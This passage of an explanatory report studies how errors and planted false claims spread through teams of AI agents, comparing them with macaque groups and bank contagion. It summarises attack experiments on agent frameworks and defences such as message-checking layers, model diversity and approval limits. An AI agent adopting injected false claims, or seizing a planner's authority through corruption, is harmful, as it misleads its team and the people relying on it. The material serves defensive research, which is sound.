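In a real network from the Chilean Andes, the highest core number was 4, and the simplified model collapsed when K reached 4. The full equations gave similar results for realistic death rates. Every real network that Morone and colleagues examined was on the stable side of the predicted line, but this is a weak test because collapsed ecosystems would be unlikely to appear in the data.

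If each of the nine agents needs at least three working partners, x cannot work, but both groups can. Removing any member of a group then leaves the other three with two partners each, so the whole group stops. All eight group members are therefore keystones, while removing x, which has the highest betweenness, has no effect. But real agents more often need one particular partner, as the shop's forecaster needs the collector. The k-core cannot represent that because it treats all partners as interchangeable.

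### Eigenvector centrality in a star

Eigenvector centrality gives a member a high score if its neighbours have high scores:

ρ(A) uᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ uⱼ

Here uᵢ is agent i's score, aᵢⱼ is 1 if agents i and j are connected and 0 otherwise, and ρ(A) is the spectral radius. In the linear model of error spread with two-way links, an error that starts at agent i eventually grows to a size proportional to uᵢ. Xie and colleagues therefore predict that an error is most dangerous when planted at the agent with the highest score.

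In a two-way star with m workers, let h be the hub's score and w be each worker's. The formula gives ρ(A)h = mw for the hub and ρ(A)w = h for a worker, so ρ(A) = √m and h = √m × w. Xie and colleagues' stars each have three workers, so the hub's score is about 1.73 times a worker's. But in CrewAI, an error planted at the hub reached 6.29 times as many agents as one planted at a worker, and in LangGraph it reached 10.31 times as many.

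The two ratios need not match. The eigenvector ratio compares two errors that grow without limit, while the measured ratio compares the share of the four agents that had adopted each error by the end. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, which the hub's errors had reached. The measured ratio would have been 1 if a worker's error had also reached every agent, and 4 if it had stayed with that worker.

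The actual ratios were above 4 because the corrupted worker itself often did not use the error. The eigenvector calculation cannot account for this because it assumes the first agent holds the error from the start.

It also assumes that hubs and workers convince each other equally easily. If the hub convinces a worker with probability β₁ and a worker convinces the hub with probability β₂, the predicted ratio becomes √(mβ₁/β₂). A hub that is four times as convincing as its workers would have a ratio of 3.46 instead of 1.73. A diagram without these probabilities can therefore understate the importance of a hub whose workers tend to obey it.

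Eigenvector centrality, degree and betweenness all correctly rank the hub of a star network first, so a star can't show which metric is best. The nine-agent network would be a better test because the metrics rank its agents differently.

### The spectral radius across six frameworks

The spectral radius describes a whole network, so it should predict which teams are fragile rather than which agents are keystones. We can test this with results from Xie and colleagues, who attacked teams of four agents with persuasive false claims. The adoption chance β comes from fitting the spreading equation to those results.

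| Framework | Topology | Spectral radius | Fitted β | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 0.36 | 98.6% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 0.27 | 99.7% |
| LangGraph | Star | 1.73 | 0.47 | 99.7% |
| CrewAI | Star | 1.73 | 0.22 | 42.2% |
| LangChain | Chain | 0 | 0.99 | 96.1% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 0 | 0.59 | 94.4% |

As in the codeword test, the spectral radius wrongly ranks the chains as safest. It also gives the two stars the same score despite their very different results.

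Including the agents' behaviour in a metric helps to predict fragility. In other runs on LangGraph and AutoGen, Xie and colleagues calculated βρ(A) − δ, where δ is the correction rate. Without a defence, the values were 0.65 and 0.68, and the false claim reached 80 and 76 per cent of agents. With a filter that checked messages, the values were between 0.07 and 0.15, and the claim reached 4 to 18 per cent of agents.

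However, all of these values are above zero, so the equation predicted early growth even where the filter contained the claim. The result describes the spread well, but the researchers estimated β and δ from the same runs whose outcomes they were comparing, so it is not a prediction made beforehand.

### How much does position explain among AI agents?

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, tested a position-based formula more directly. They pushed one agent towards an extreme view on a human value, such as detachment from worldly concerns, by adding strongly biased answers to its input. Another model then scored how far the agents producing the final output had shifted. The formula predicts a shift proportional to:

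bR / (1 + in-degree)

Here b is how far an agent's view moves when the average view in its input moves by one point, and R is the share of output agents that the pushed agent can reach. The formula divides by one plus the in-degree because an agent that also hears from many unbiased agents should be harder to sway.

Across 144 combinations of value, topology and position, the correlation between predicted and measured shifts was only 0.34, so the formula explained about 12 per cent of the variation. This figure may slightly understate how well the formula predicts shifts, because the networks had between four and 11 agents and Liu and colleagues warn against comparing shifts across sizes. The formula was useful in the mesh, where the correlation was 0.67, and in the chain (0.52), but slightly misleading in the star (−0.23).

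The formula's failure in star networks doesn't rule out a better one. The tests also used a single small model, Qwen3-8B, and measured changes in expressed values, not task errors. But they show that the network diagram leaves out a lot. In separate tests of single agents, the average value of b ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. Replacing an agent's model could therefore change its influence considerably, even if its position in the network stayed the same.

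The choice of harm measure also matters, because a metric that predicts the average shift well could still miss a serious failure in one output agent. In a further 60 combinations, the output agent that shifted most moved on average 2.4 times as far as the typical one.

### Do contagion measures predict bank failures?

Banks are a tougher test of network metrics because some banks fail, so researchers can compare actual failures with the results of DebtRank. DebtRank is suited to modeling losses that spread gradually through loans between banks.

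Doyle (2020), in *Using Network Interbank Contagion in Bank Default Prediction*, used 2009 data on about 7,000 US commercial banks to predict which would fail in the first quarter of 2010. Doyle used DebtRank to estimate the percentage of its equity that each bank would lose through other banks. The predictors were this contagion measure and five standard measures, including two capital ratios, each recorded in four quarters.

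A regression designed to discard weak predictors kept seven of these 24 readings, including contagion in the last quarter of 2009. When that reading improved by one standard deviation, the odds of failure were 14 per cent lower. For the same improvement in the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its assets, they were 84 per cent lower. Contagion therefore seemed to help predict failure, but much less than a bank's own capital did.

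Even this small effect is uncertain. The data had about 50 surviving banks for every failed one, so Doyle copied failed banks at random until the two groups were equal in size. The copies add no independent evidence, so they make the result look more certain than it is. The models classified 94 to 98 per cent of cases correctly, but Doyle did not report their accuracy without the contagion measure. Doyle also had no data on individual loans and reconstructed the network from each bank's total lending and borrowing, so the contagion measure contained little information about a bank's real position.

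*Network linkages to predict bank distress* (Constantin, Peltonen and Sarlin, 2018) found that adding network links to models that warn of distress at European banks consistently improved on models that used only each bank's own data. However, the paper inferred the links from how banks' share prices behaved in extreme conditions, so two banks could appear connected because they held similar assets, even if neither owed the other anything. The improvement is good evidence that banks' problems are related, but it does not show that one bank's losses caused another's.

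Some apparent effects of centrality may be effects of size. In the *Bank Networks from Text* (2014) regressions, a bank's centrality was statistically significant by itself, but not after the model included the bank's total assets or deposits.

### Balance sheets or network position?

Ferracci and Cimini (2021), in *Systemic risk in empirical interbank networks*, isolated the effect of who lends to whom by shuffling loans. They took records of overnight loans between banks on an electronic market from 2005 to 2012 and generated 1,000 random networks for each year. On average, each bank kept the same number of lenders and borrowers and the same total loans and debts, but its partners changed. Any consistent difference between the real and random networks must therefore come from the choice of partners.

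Researchers reduced every bank's equity slightly and used DebtRank to calculate the further losses. In most years, the real network lost about as much as random networks did, so balance sheets and numbers of partners were enough to estimate the total loss.

The clearest exception was 2009, after the failure of Lehman Brothers. With an initial loss of 0.5 per cent of equity, the real network's further losses were 14.8 per cent lower than expected, a gap of 3.3 standard deviations. Ferracci and Cimini suggest that banks had begun to choose their partners more carefully. In 2012, the further losses were 50 per cent higher than expected, but this finding is less certain because the random networks varied so much that the gap was only 1.18 standard deviations.

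Network position mattered more for the damage caused by single banks. When Ferracci and Cimini made each bank default in turn, many did noticeably more or less damage than expected from their balance sheets. This difference almost disappeared when only defaults could spread losses. A regulator might therefore be able to estimate total losses from balance sheets but need data on the actual loans to find keystone banks, at least if losses can spread before a bank defaults.

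The study may understate the importance of the network as a whole. The random networks preserved each bank's number of partners (its degree), so the estimated effect of balance sheets includes any effect of degree. The records also lacked the banks' equity, so Ferracci and Cimini estimated it from other data. They used the same estimates in the real and random networks, so errors are more likely to affect the size of the losses than the comparison between the two.

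### Concentration of dependence

For predicting common-mode failure, the Herfindahl index that Nagaraj and Lee propose is more useful than any measure of an agent's position in the network. The index is the sum of the squares of each model's share of the agents. If eight of nine agents run on one model and the ninth runs on another, the index is (8/9)² + (1/9)² = 0.80.

The lowest possible value depends on the number of agents, which makes networks of different sizes hard to compare. *Network topology of the Argentine interbank money market* (2020) corrects a similar index of trading between banks in this way:

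H* = (H − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

H* is the chance that two different agents picked at random run on the same model. It is 0 if every agent has its own model and 1 if they all share one. For the nine agents, H* is 0.78.

The evidence for this index is indirect. Outages have affected many users of one company's models at once, and models often make the same mistakes, but neither fact shows that the index ranks real networks by the harm they suffer. The index also leaves out how often a model fails. An organisation would have to calculate it for cloud regions and tools as well to reflect shared infrastructure.

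### How the metrics compare

| Metric | Failure it suits | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Corruption that travels one step, or starts in several places | Best of the metrics tested when an epidemic had several starting points | Hubs at the edge of a network spread little |
| Betweenness | Removal of a bridge | Finds agent x, whose loss separates the two groups | Worst predictor of epidemic size, and unrelated to macaques' social power |
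| Eigenvector centrality | Corruption that circulates for many rounds | Ranks the hub of a star first | Degree does the same, and the predicted ratio is far from the measured one |
| Spectral radius | Errors circulating in a whole network | Tracks the spread when combined with fitted adoption and correction rates | Is zero for chains, where 94 to 96 per cent of attacks succeeded |
| k-core | Corruption from one source, or loss of mutual support | Beat degree and betweenness for single starting points | Overrates close-knit groups with little outside contact |
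| DebtRank | Losses that pass gradually along loans | Adds somewhat to predictions of bank failure | A bank's own capital predicts much more, and results depend on the assumed loss rule |
| Concentration of dependence | Common-mode failure | Agents on one model share its outages and many of its errors | Can miss shared infrastructure |

### A program that learns to find keystones

Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing network resilience theories with symbolized reinforcement learning*, let a program discover its own metric. The program removed one node at a time from a simulated network and learned by trial and error to make the network collapse with as few removals as possible. A second program then searched for a short formula that reproduced its choices, and the researchers picked the most plausible of the best candidates. The formula was:

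dᵢ × sᵢ

Node i has degree dᵢ and state sᵢ, which is its normal level of activity, such as how active a gene is. A hub is therefore a keystone only if it is also active, and an active node with few connections may matter more than an inactive hub.

Zheng and colleagues compared the formula with eight other methods, including degree, on real maps of gene and nerve-cell networks. On average, the other methods had to remove 56 per cent more nodes to collapse the gene networks and about 20 per cent more to collapse the nerve-cell networks. In networks small enough to check every combination of removals, the formula came very close to the best possible choice.

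The formula also suggests that an attacker can do the most damage by removing a few of the most connected nodes when those nodes are also the most active. In two types of simulated network, removing the correlation between degree and activity raised the number of removals needed for collapse by at least 183 per cent.

These results are good evidence that a map of connections is not enough to predict fragility. But the eight other methods used only the connections, so beating them shows that adding activity helps, but not how much degree adds to activity alone. The wiring came from real organisms, but the collapses were simulated, with equations determining what happened when a node disappeared.

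The naming-game simulations also suggest that activity matters for AI agents, since a hub's influence came largely from having more conversations. If x exchanged ten times as many messages as each connector, its score would be 2 × 10 = 20 and each connector's would be 4 × 1 = 4, so the formula would rank x first. But nobody has established that message volume is the right measure of an AI agent's state.

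An agent's job can matter more than how many messages it sends. In *PublicAgent*, removing the agent that found data or the one that analysed it led to complete failure in 243 to 280 cases. Removing the agent that interpreted the question or the one that wrote the report usually only made the result worse. Counting links or messages would identify the essential agents only if they were also the busiest or best connected.

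## How far do the comparisons with primates and banks carry over to AI agents?

Economists faced a similar question after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when an ecologist and a central banker proposed studying banks as an ecosystem. The proposal led to a dispute over how much anyone could safely conclude from the comparison.

### From food webs to banks

Until the 1970s, many ecologists believed that a food web became more stable as it gained links between species. The zoologist Robert May showed that the opposite was true in large random model webs. If each species has m links on average and α is their average strength, the web becomes unstable once:

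mα² > 1

With an average strength of 0.4, for example, a web with six links per species is stable and one with seven is not.

In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (January 2011), Haldane and May argued that too much complexity could destabilise banks in the same way. They suggested that the largest and best-connected banks should hold more capital, that banks should differ more from one another, and that regulators should divide the system into more separate parts. They conceded major differences between banking and ecology. Today's ecosystems have survived a long evolution, whereas financial systems are recent and governments protect some of the biggest banks. They called their models oversimplified and their policy lessons tentative.

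Johnson objected in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, published in the same issue of *Nature*. A paper plane can help to explain flight, but nobody would want to travel in one scaled up to the size of an airliner. In a model of a complex system, a small change in what counts as a node, link or infection can turn a stable result into an unstable one. Johnson therefore wanted models to be rigorously tested against financial data before anyone proposed a policy. He added that nodes and links in markets can change equally quickly, which standard models of food webs and disease do not allow for.

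The economist Thomas Lux, writing alongside Johnson, defended the comparison because similar patterns of connection might lead to similar behaviour in very different systems, though Lux did not want to treat banks as predators and prey. Economics had little to offer instead, because its usual models left out how banks and investors affect one another. Even so, Lux wanted researchers to go beyond analogy and study how banks choose their connections.

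Haldane and May do not seem to have answered Johnson directly, but May's later work bears on the objection. *Size and complexity in model financial systems* (Arinaminpathy, Kapadia and May, 2012) simulated a simplified banking system with eight large banks and 192 small ones, according to Princeton University's *In financial ecosystems, big banks trample economic habitats and spread fiscal disease* (2012). When a large bank failed, the whole system had a more than 16 per cent chance of collapsing, while the failure of a small bank carried no such risk. Kapadia said the models "aren't set up to make quantitative estimates", which concedes part of Johnson's point. The researchers still used them to argue that large banks should hold proportionally more capital.

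Battiston, Caldarelli, May and colleagues (2016) showed in *The price of complexity in financial networks* that small errors about who has contracts with whom can cause large errors in the estimated probability of a systemic default, which is close to what Johnson had warned about. But in *Pathways towards instability in financial networks*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2017) found a result that depends much less on such details. A network in which losses pass along loans can amplify small shocks indefinitely only if it contains loops. They started with a loop-free network of 50 European banks and added contracts at random, while keeping each bank's total lending the same. The network could become unstable when only 3 per cent of the possible contracts existed.

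Whether it did would depend on how quickly a bank's chance of default rises as the bank loses equity. The finding about loops probably carries over to errors that circulate among AI agents, but not to damage done in a single pass.

### Shared losses and copied errors

When a bank fails, its creditors share the loss. Unless bankruptcy or falling prices destroy further value, their shares add up to no more than the original loss, as in the example of banks A, B and C. Haldane and May estimate that if each bank has z creditors, the shock from unpaid loans shrinks by a factor of about z at each step.

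Every agent that receives a false claim receives all of it, whereas a failed bank's loss is split among its creditors. If an agent sends a false claim to five others and they all adopt it, six agents hold it, including the sender. The table compares this with a failed bank that passes on a loss of 100 to creditors with equity of 10 each.

| Number of creditors or recipients | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
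| Loss per creditor | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Creditors that fail | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Agents holding the claim if every recipient adopts it | 2 | 6 | 21 |
| Average number holding it if a fifth of recipients adopt it | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |

When the loss is split among 20 creditors, they all survive, although a large enough loss would still bring them all down, as Acemoglu and colleagues found for dense networks. Adding recipients dilutes a false claim only if it makes each of them less likely to adopt it, so AI networks are more fragile than loan networks in this respect.

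Other kinds of financial contagion may be closer to a copied error. Haldane and May point out that fire sales do more damage as more banks fail. Banks may also hoard cash by refusing to lend to each other, which forces others to do the same. This shock does not weaken by being divided among creditors.

The harm from an error also depends on what agents do with it, not just on how many accept it. Five agents in one shop may all accept a wrong forecast and still place only one wrong order, whereas five agents serving different shops could place five. Niu and colleagues counted how many neighbours adopted an error but did not measure the resulting harm. An experiment that changed only the number of recipients and measured the harm from their actions would show how much copying contributes to it.

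### Similar banks and identical agents

Haldane and May also warned that banks had become too alike. Each bank had diversified its assets to protect itself, which left them all holding much the same mix.

Their simplest example has N banks and N unrelated assets. Each asset has a small chance ε of losing so much value that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If every bank holds a different asset, they all fail together with probability εᴺ. If every bank holds an equal share of each asset, either all of them fail or none does, and the probability that they fail is:

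Nᴺεᴺ / N!

With five banks and an ε of 1 per cent, the results are:

| | Chance that a particular bank fails | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each holds a different asset | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Each holds the same mix of all five | 1 in 384 million | 1 in 384 million |
| All hold the same single asset | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Holding the same mix makes a total collapse 26 times as likely, but makes each bank far safer. The last row, which is not in Haldane and May's example, is the closest match for five agents that depend on one foundation model. The agents are as alike as the banks in the second row, but none of them has spread its risk.

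Here too, agents are more fragile than banks, at least if the shared model fails as often as the alternatives. Records of how often each model fails and how many agents stop each time would show whether a popular model is reliable enough to offset the risk of sharing it.

### What would play the part of capital?

A bank's capital absorbs its losses before they reach its creditors. Nagaraj and Lee explain that this works because capital and losses are both amounts of money, and because a later gain can make up for an earlier loss. In the mathematics of risk, the idea takes this form:

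risk(X + m) = risk(X) − m

X is the uncertain value of what a bank holds, and m is extra capital. Adding 10 of capital therefore cancels 10 of risk.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have nothing equivalent. They propose describing an agent's risk by the set of safeguards that would make it acceptable, instead of by an amount of capital. They do adapt another formula from banking, in which the expected loss on a loan is the chance of default times the share of the money lost times the amount owed. In their version, an agent's expected harm is the chance of a harmful action times its severity times how far its effects reach.

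They are largely right about corruption. An agent's main protection against a false claim is its ability to check the claim, and checking doesn't work like capital. A bank with capital of 10 can absorb two losses of 4, but a third makes it fail. An agent that catches 90 per cent of false claims has a 73 per cent chance of catching three in a row. Its chance of catching the next one is still 90 per cent, but any claim it misses gets through in full.

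The size of an error may also have the opposite effect on agents from the one it has on banks. A bank's capital absorbs small losses but not large ones, whereas the shop's checker is more likely to question an order for 5,000 umbrellas than one for 60. If so, agents are more fragile than banks when errors are small and plausible, and less fragile when they are absurd. Planting errors of different sizes in the same team would test this.

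When an agent is removed, spare time is a better counterpart to a bank's capital. Suppose the team has an hour more than it needs to finish the shop's order, and the collector takes 20 minutes to restart after each crash. The team can absorb three crashes, but a fourth makes the order late. Like capital, spare time is measured in the same unit as the loss, and each delay leaves less of it.

The shop could also set aside money to cover mistakes, such as unwanted umbrellas. Unlike a bank's capital, which stops a loss from reaching the bank's creditors, this money would not stop the false forecast from reaching the buyer. It also could not undo some harms, such as an agent publishing a patient's medical records.

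### Restarting a lost agent

When a matriarch dies, no other monkey can take over her relationships. An agent is easier to replace, because the software can start another copy of the same model with the same instructions. If the software has saved the agent's memory, the copy can have that too. Whether this helps depends on what went wrong:

| Cause of the failure | Restart with saved memory | Restart with empty memory |
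|---|---|---|
| The agent's computer crashes | Continues from the last save | Can do the job, but may have to repeat earlier work |
| The agent's memory contains a false claim | Repeats the error | Starts without the claim, but may adopt it again |
| The model or the instructions are faulty | Repeats the error | Repeats the error |
| A password has expired | Still has no access | Still has no access |

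Clearing an agent's memory may not be enough if its neighbours still hold the false claim. If four neighbours each independently have a 20 per cent chance of convincing it, there is a 59 per cent chance that it adopts the claim again in the next round. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents also store unverified claims and reuse them later, and that errors can spread through shared memory and the document collections agents search. Restarting the agent would not remove those copies either.

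A replacement planner with an empty memory also has no record of what the original agreed with the other agents. Those agents still have the original's messages, so they may trust the replacement as much as they trusted the original.

Having agents that are easy to replace makes an AI network less fragile when the cause of a failure affects only one agent, but not when the replacement depends on the same faulty model, memory or password. Researchers could test how much of an agent's importance lies in its memory by stopping it halfway through a task and comparing a replacement that has its memory with one that does not. If both did equally well, the team would depend on the role rather than on that particular agent. Researchers can't make this comparison with monkeys because they can't replace a matriarch with a copy that lacks her history.

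### Where authority comes from

A policing macaque has authority because the others accept that it would win a fight. This acceptance takes time to build, which may be one reason no other monkey clearly took over in the Georgia experiment.

An agent's authority comes from its assigned role. In the sepsis experiment, the project manager created a safety lead just by naming one and giving it permission to change any file, though the other agents had no reason to fear it.

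An agent's permissions and its influence over other agents can fail separately. If the software lets only the checker release orders, that rule holds whatever the other agents write. But if the planner can only tell the buyer what to order, its authority depends on the buyer's instructions and on how the buyer's model responds to them. A safety lead could therefore lose its permissions and still give good advice, or be ignored by the other agents and still be able to change their files.

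Losing an authority therefore matters less in an AI team than in a macaque group, as long as someone can appoint a successor quickly. Corruption is more dangerous, because an attacker who gains control of the planner immediately has all its authority, whereas a monkey can't acquire another's rank by imitating it. A policing macaque does little more than stop fights, but a planner tells the other agents what to do and can mislead them all, as the hubs did in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

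Researchers could test the first of these claims by removing a safety lead during a task, with and without naming a successor. They could also have an ordinary worker announce that it was the safety lead, to test whether agents defer only to the agent assigned the role or to any agent that claims the title. If the others obeyed the worker, authority in that team would be easier to take over than authority in a macaque group.

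### Links that change during a task

Macaques build their relationships over years, but some agents can start or stop exchanging messages with others in the middle of a task. A diagram of these agents' links may therefore be accurate when the task begins and wrong before it ends, so Johnson's objection about changing links applies even more strongly to them than to banks.

Developers often fix in advance which agents in a team can communicate. A fixed diagram of those connections then describes the agents better than it would describe monkeys or banks.

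When agents can change their links, the changes may help or harm the network. If the planner at the centre of a star network fails, the other agents could message each other directly and finish the order. But they might all turn to the same substitute, which would become a new hub with no backup. Cutting off an agent that sends false claims stops it from spreading them, but the team also loses that agent's useful work.

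Kapadia told Princeton University that financial contagion spreads faster when banks isolate themselves, because they deprive others of loans, whereas isolating a sick person can stop a disease. Fear then makes the shortage of loans worse. *A Review of Micro-Based Systemic Risk Research from Multiple Perspectives* also gives changing expectations as one reason financial networks are more complicated than food webs or the spread of disease. It is unclear whether AI agents have an equivalent of panic, but an agent that stopped accepting messages after one bad experience would miss later corrections.

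Flexible links make AI networks different from primate groups and banking networks, but not more or less fragile in general. Researchers can test how these links affect fragility by removing the same agent from two teams that are identical except that only one can change its links, then comparing how much work each team completes correctly.

### Are the analogies worth using?

The comparisons are useful mainly because they draw attention to effects that are easy to miss in a diagram of the messages between agents. The macaque experiments showed that the remaining members of a group may change their behaviour after others are removed. Banks with no contract between them can still fail together if they hold the same assets. Both effects are good reasons to test whole teams of agents and to record what they depend on.

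*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) argues more broadly against comparisons with finance. It says that systemic risk always depends on the field in which it arises, and that the pattern of interactions in a financial collapse probably occurs nowhere else. It accepts that pandemics and computer viruses may share a pattern. False claims may belong with them, since a claim, like a virus, can copy itself to a new host without leaving the old one.

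An analogy can also be correct without adding anything new. In Scientific American's *Too Contagious to Fail* (2011), the economist Philip Dybvig called Haldane and May's proposals "really a version of Glass-Steagall", an American law that had separated investment banks from commercial ones. Similarly, an engineer can see that a star network needs a backup for its hub without knowing anything about macaques.

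The comparisons with primates and banks are more useful for choosing experiments than for setting rules. Limiting how much a bank may lend to one borrower makes sense because the bank's capital can absorb a loss of known size. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a limit on how many agents one planner may direct, which would need its own evidence, such as how often those agents reject the planner's mistakes.

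## What can limit a cascade, and what does it cost?

Some measures make agents less likely to adopt a false claim, or more likely to correct it. Others limit how many agents or actions an error can reach, or how many agents depend on the same model. Each one takes time, costs money or loses useful information. A measure that works against one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

### Checking claims before other agents read them

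Xie and colleagues built a software layer that checks each message between agents before the recipient can read it. They designed it to lower the adoption chance β and raise the correction rate δ without changing who can message whom.

The layer uses GPT-4o-mini to split a message into separate claims. A smaller language model then compares each claim with a record of claims the layer has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the record goes through. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, the layer removes the claim and sends the rest.

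Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The layer has three settings for these uncertain claims:

- Speed labels them as uncertain and passes them on.
- Balanced looks up uncertain claims from hubs, meaning agents that combine others' work or make decisions, in a reference collection, and GPT-4o-mini judges the evidence. It treats other agents' uncertain claims as Speed does.
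- Strict looks up every uncertain claim.

Suppose the forecaster writes that the shop sold 500 umbrellas last week. If the record contains the true figure of 50, the layer blocks the claim. If the record has no figure, Balanced labels the claim and lets it through, but looks it up when the planner repeats it to the other agents.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on a chain (MetaGPT), a mesh (AutoGen) and a star (LangGraph), using both plain and persuasive false claims. They compared the layer with agents that reviewed their own messages, a filter that checked whole messages, and a guard that allowed messages only along approved routes. The table gives averages. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes, and developers usually pay for each one.

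| | Runs that ended without the error | Runs that also produced a usable result | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter for whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Approved routes only | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

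In a separate test, teams with no protection used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. Runs with the layer used roughly three, four or eight times as many tokens, depending on the setting, and took about four to five times as long. This comparison is rough because the layer's figures cover only runs with a usable, error-free result, which the unprotected teams in that test almost never produced.

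Most of the protection came from blocking contradictions. Speed never looks up uncertain claims, yet it kept the error out of 89 per cent of final results. When Xie and colleagues let the layer detect problems but not block them, only 3 per cent of runs ended without the error, though the layer still used about 35,000 tokens. Gong and colleagues likewise found that labelling a message as unverified made no clear difference.

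Checking hubs more strictly helped most in the star. When the false claim was presented as company policy, 58 per cent of LangGraph runs ended without the error under Speed, 86 per cent under Balanced and 85 per cent under Strict. But Balanced used about as many tokens there as Strict, probably because most of the uncertain claims came from the hub. In the MetaGPT chain, Balanced used less than half as many tokens as Strict, but 88 per cent of runs ended without the error, compared with 95 per cent under Strict.

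The averages also hide some failures. False claims presented as urgent security warnings got through in 23 per cent of LangGraph runs under all three settings. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the checks, and the researchers built the reference collection themselves. A reference collection cannot contain facts that are not yet known, such as a shop's sales next week. The layer reads every message, so a fault in it could affect the whole team, as with any central filter.

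The layer is harder to justify against ordinary mistakes. Without protection, plain false claims reached the final result in fewer than 10 per cent of AutoGen and LangGraph runs, so the layer had little to prevent. But in MetaGPT they did so in 21 per cent of runs, and Speed reduced this to about 4 per cent.

### Using more than one model

Checking messages can't stop a common-mode failure, but using several models reduces the number of agents that depend on any one of them.

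In the earlier example, ten agents each fail on 1 per cent of tasks, and a tenth of those failures come from a fault in their shared model. Suppose five of the agents now run on model A and five on model B. Each model has a fault on one task in 1,000, independently of the other. The last column of the table adds a third model, with the agents split into groups of four, three and three.

| Chance per task | One model | Two models | Three models |
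|---|---|---|---|
| All ten agents fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Six or more fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Five or more fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 17,000 |

With two models, all ten agents fail only if both models have a fault, and the probability of that is 0.001 × 0.001. But a fault in either model disables half the agents, so losing at least half of them becomes twice as likely.

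Adding a second model leaves the average number of failures per task at 0.1, so whether it helps depends on how many agents the team can lose and still work. If the ten agents decide by majority vote, wrong results become about 11 times rarer, but the vote will tie on roughly one task in 500. If the team needs more than five working agents, adding the second model makes it stop twice as often.

Real models are unlikely to be fully independent. The two models might share a data centre, for example, or misread the same document. If the correlation between their faults were only 0.1, both would fail on about one task in 10,000, 100 times as often as in the table.

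A second model also needs its own testing and perhaps its own instructions, and it may be worse than the first. If model B had faults three times as often as model A, moving five of ten agents from A to B would double the average number of failures from model faults.

Some companies already pay for similar protection against cloud failures. Form3, a payment technology company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

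### When everyone diversifies in the same way

In Haldane and May's example, banks that all held the same mix of assets were safer individually but more likely to fail together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale and colleagues, 2011) describes how a regulator that mainly wants to avoid many failures at once may therefore prefer banks to hold different mixes, even if each bank would rather diversify fully.

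The same conflict can arise with models. Suppose two companies each have ten agents like those above, and a company has to stop work if six or more of its agents fail.

| | One particular company stops | Both stop at once |
|---|---|---|
| Each splits its agents between models A and B | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| One uses only A and the other only B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Each company is about 11 times less likely to stop if it splits its agents between the two models, but both companies are then five times as likely to stop at the same time, because a fault in either model leaves both one failure away from stopping. This matters if customers rely on one company when the other is unavailable, as they might with two payment services. Neither company has much reason to give up its own protection for the sake of those customers.

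### Limiting how far an error can reach

Dividing agents into groups reduces the number of routes an error can take. If 20 agents can all message one another, there are 190 two-way links. If they are instead divided into four groups of five, with messages between groups passing only between one representative from each, there are 46 links, counting those among all members of each group. An error then has to pass through a representative to leave its group.

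Limiting the links between groups of agents also slows useful messages and makes them less likely to arrive. A message between two ordinary agents in different groups then takes three steps instead of one. If each step takes a minute and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a warning takes three minutes and arrives only 73 per cent of the time.

The guard that allowed only approved routes shows how serious a defence's drawbacks can be. It was the fastest defence Xie and colleagues tested, but against persuasive claims it produced a usable, error-free result in at most 6 per cent of runs with any framework. They adapted this guard from earlier work to compare it with their own layer, so a version tuned to these teams of agents might do better.

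Networks with fewer links don't always perform much worse. In the experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, star networks completed almost as many tasks as mesh networks. The danger is that removing links can also remove the second route for correct evidence, and that route helped the flat teams that Zhou and colleagues tested.

Separating the software connections may also leave other routes for harm to spread. Nagaraj and Lee modelled a compromised agent that can spread harm both through a technical flaw and by persuading other agents. If persuasion alone can keep the harm spreading, separating the technical connections does not contain it. Separation also does not protect against a fault in a model the agents share.

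The shop could instead limit what its agents may do. Suppose the buyer needs a person's approval to order more than 100 umbrellas, and the shop really needs 50. Given a false forecast of 500, the buyer can order at most 100 without approval, so the shop gets at most 50 unwanted umbrellas rather than 450. But when the shop does need 200, the order has to wait for approval. This kind of limit works even if every agent accepts the false forecast, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous.

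### Keeping a standby for a central agent

A standby protects against the removal of a hub. Suppose the planner is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of that time is because its model has failed. With a second planner on the same model, both are unavailable at once about one time in 900. If the second planner is equally reliable but runs on an independent model, the figure falls to one time in 10,000.

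A standby that reads every message can take over almost immediately, but it roughly doubles the cost of running the hub and reads the same false claims as the original. A standby that starts from a saved record costs little until the team needs it, but the workers have to wait while it starts and catches up. If the software mistakes a slow planner for a crashed one and switches to the standby, two planners may give instructions at once and the shop may order everything twice.

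A standby planner alone does not protect against corruption, because the software won't switch to it while the main planner is still answering. The software could compare the two planners' answers and let a person decide when they differ. That would catch some errors, but the team would have to pay to run both planners all the time and wait for a decision whenever the answers differed.

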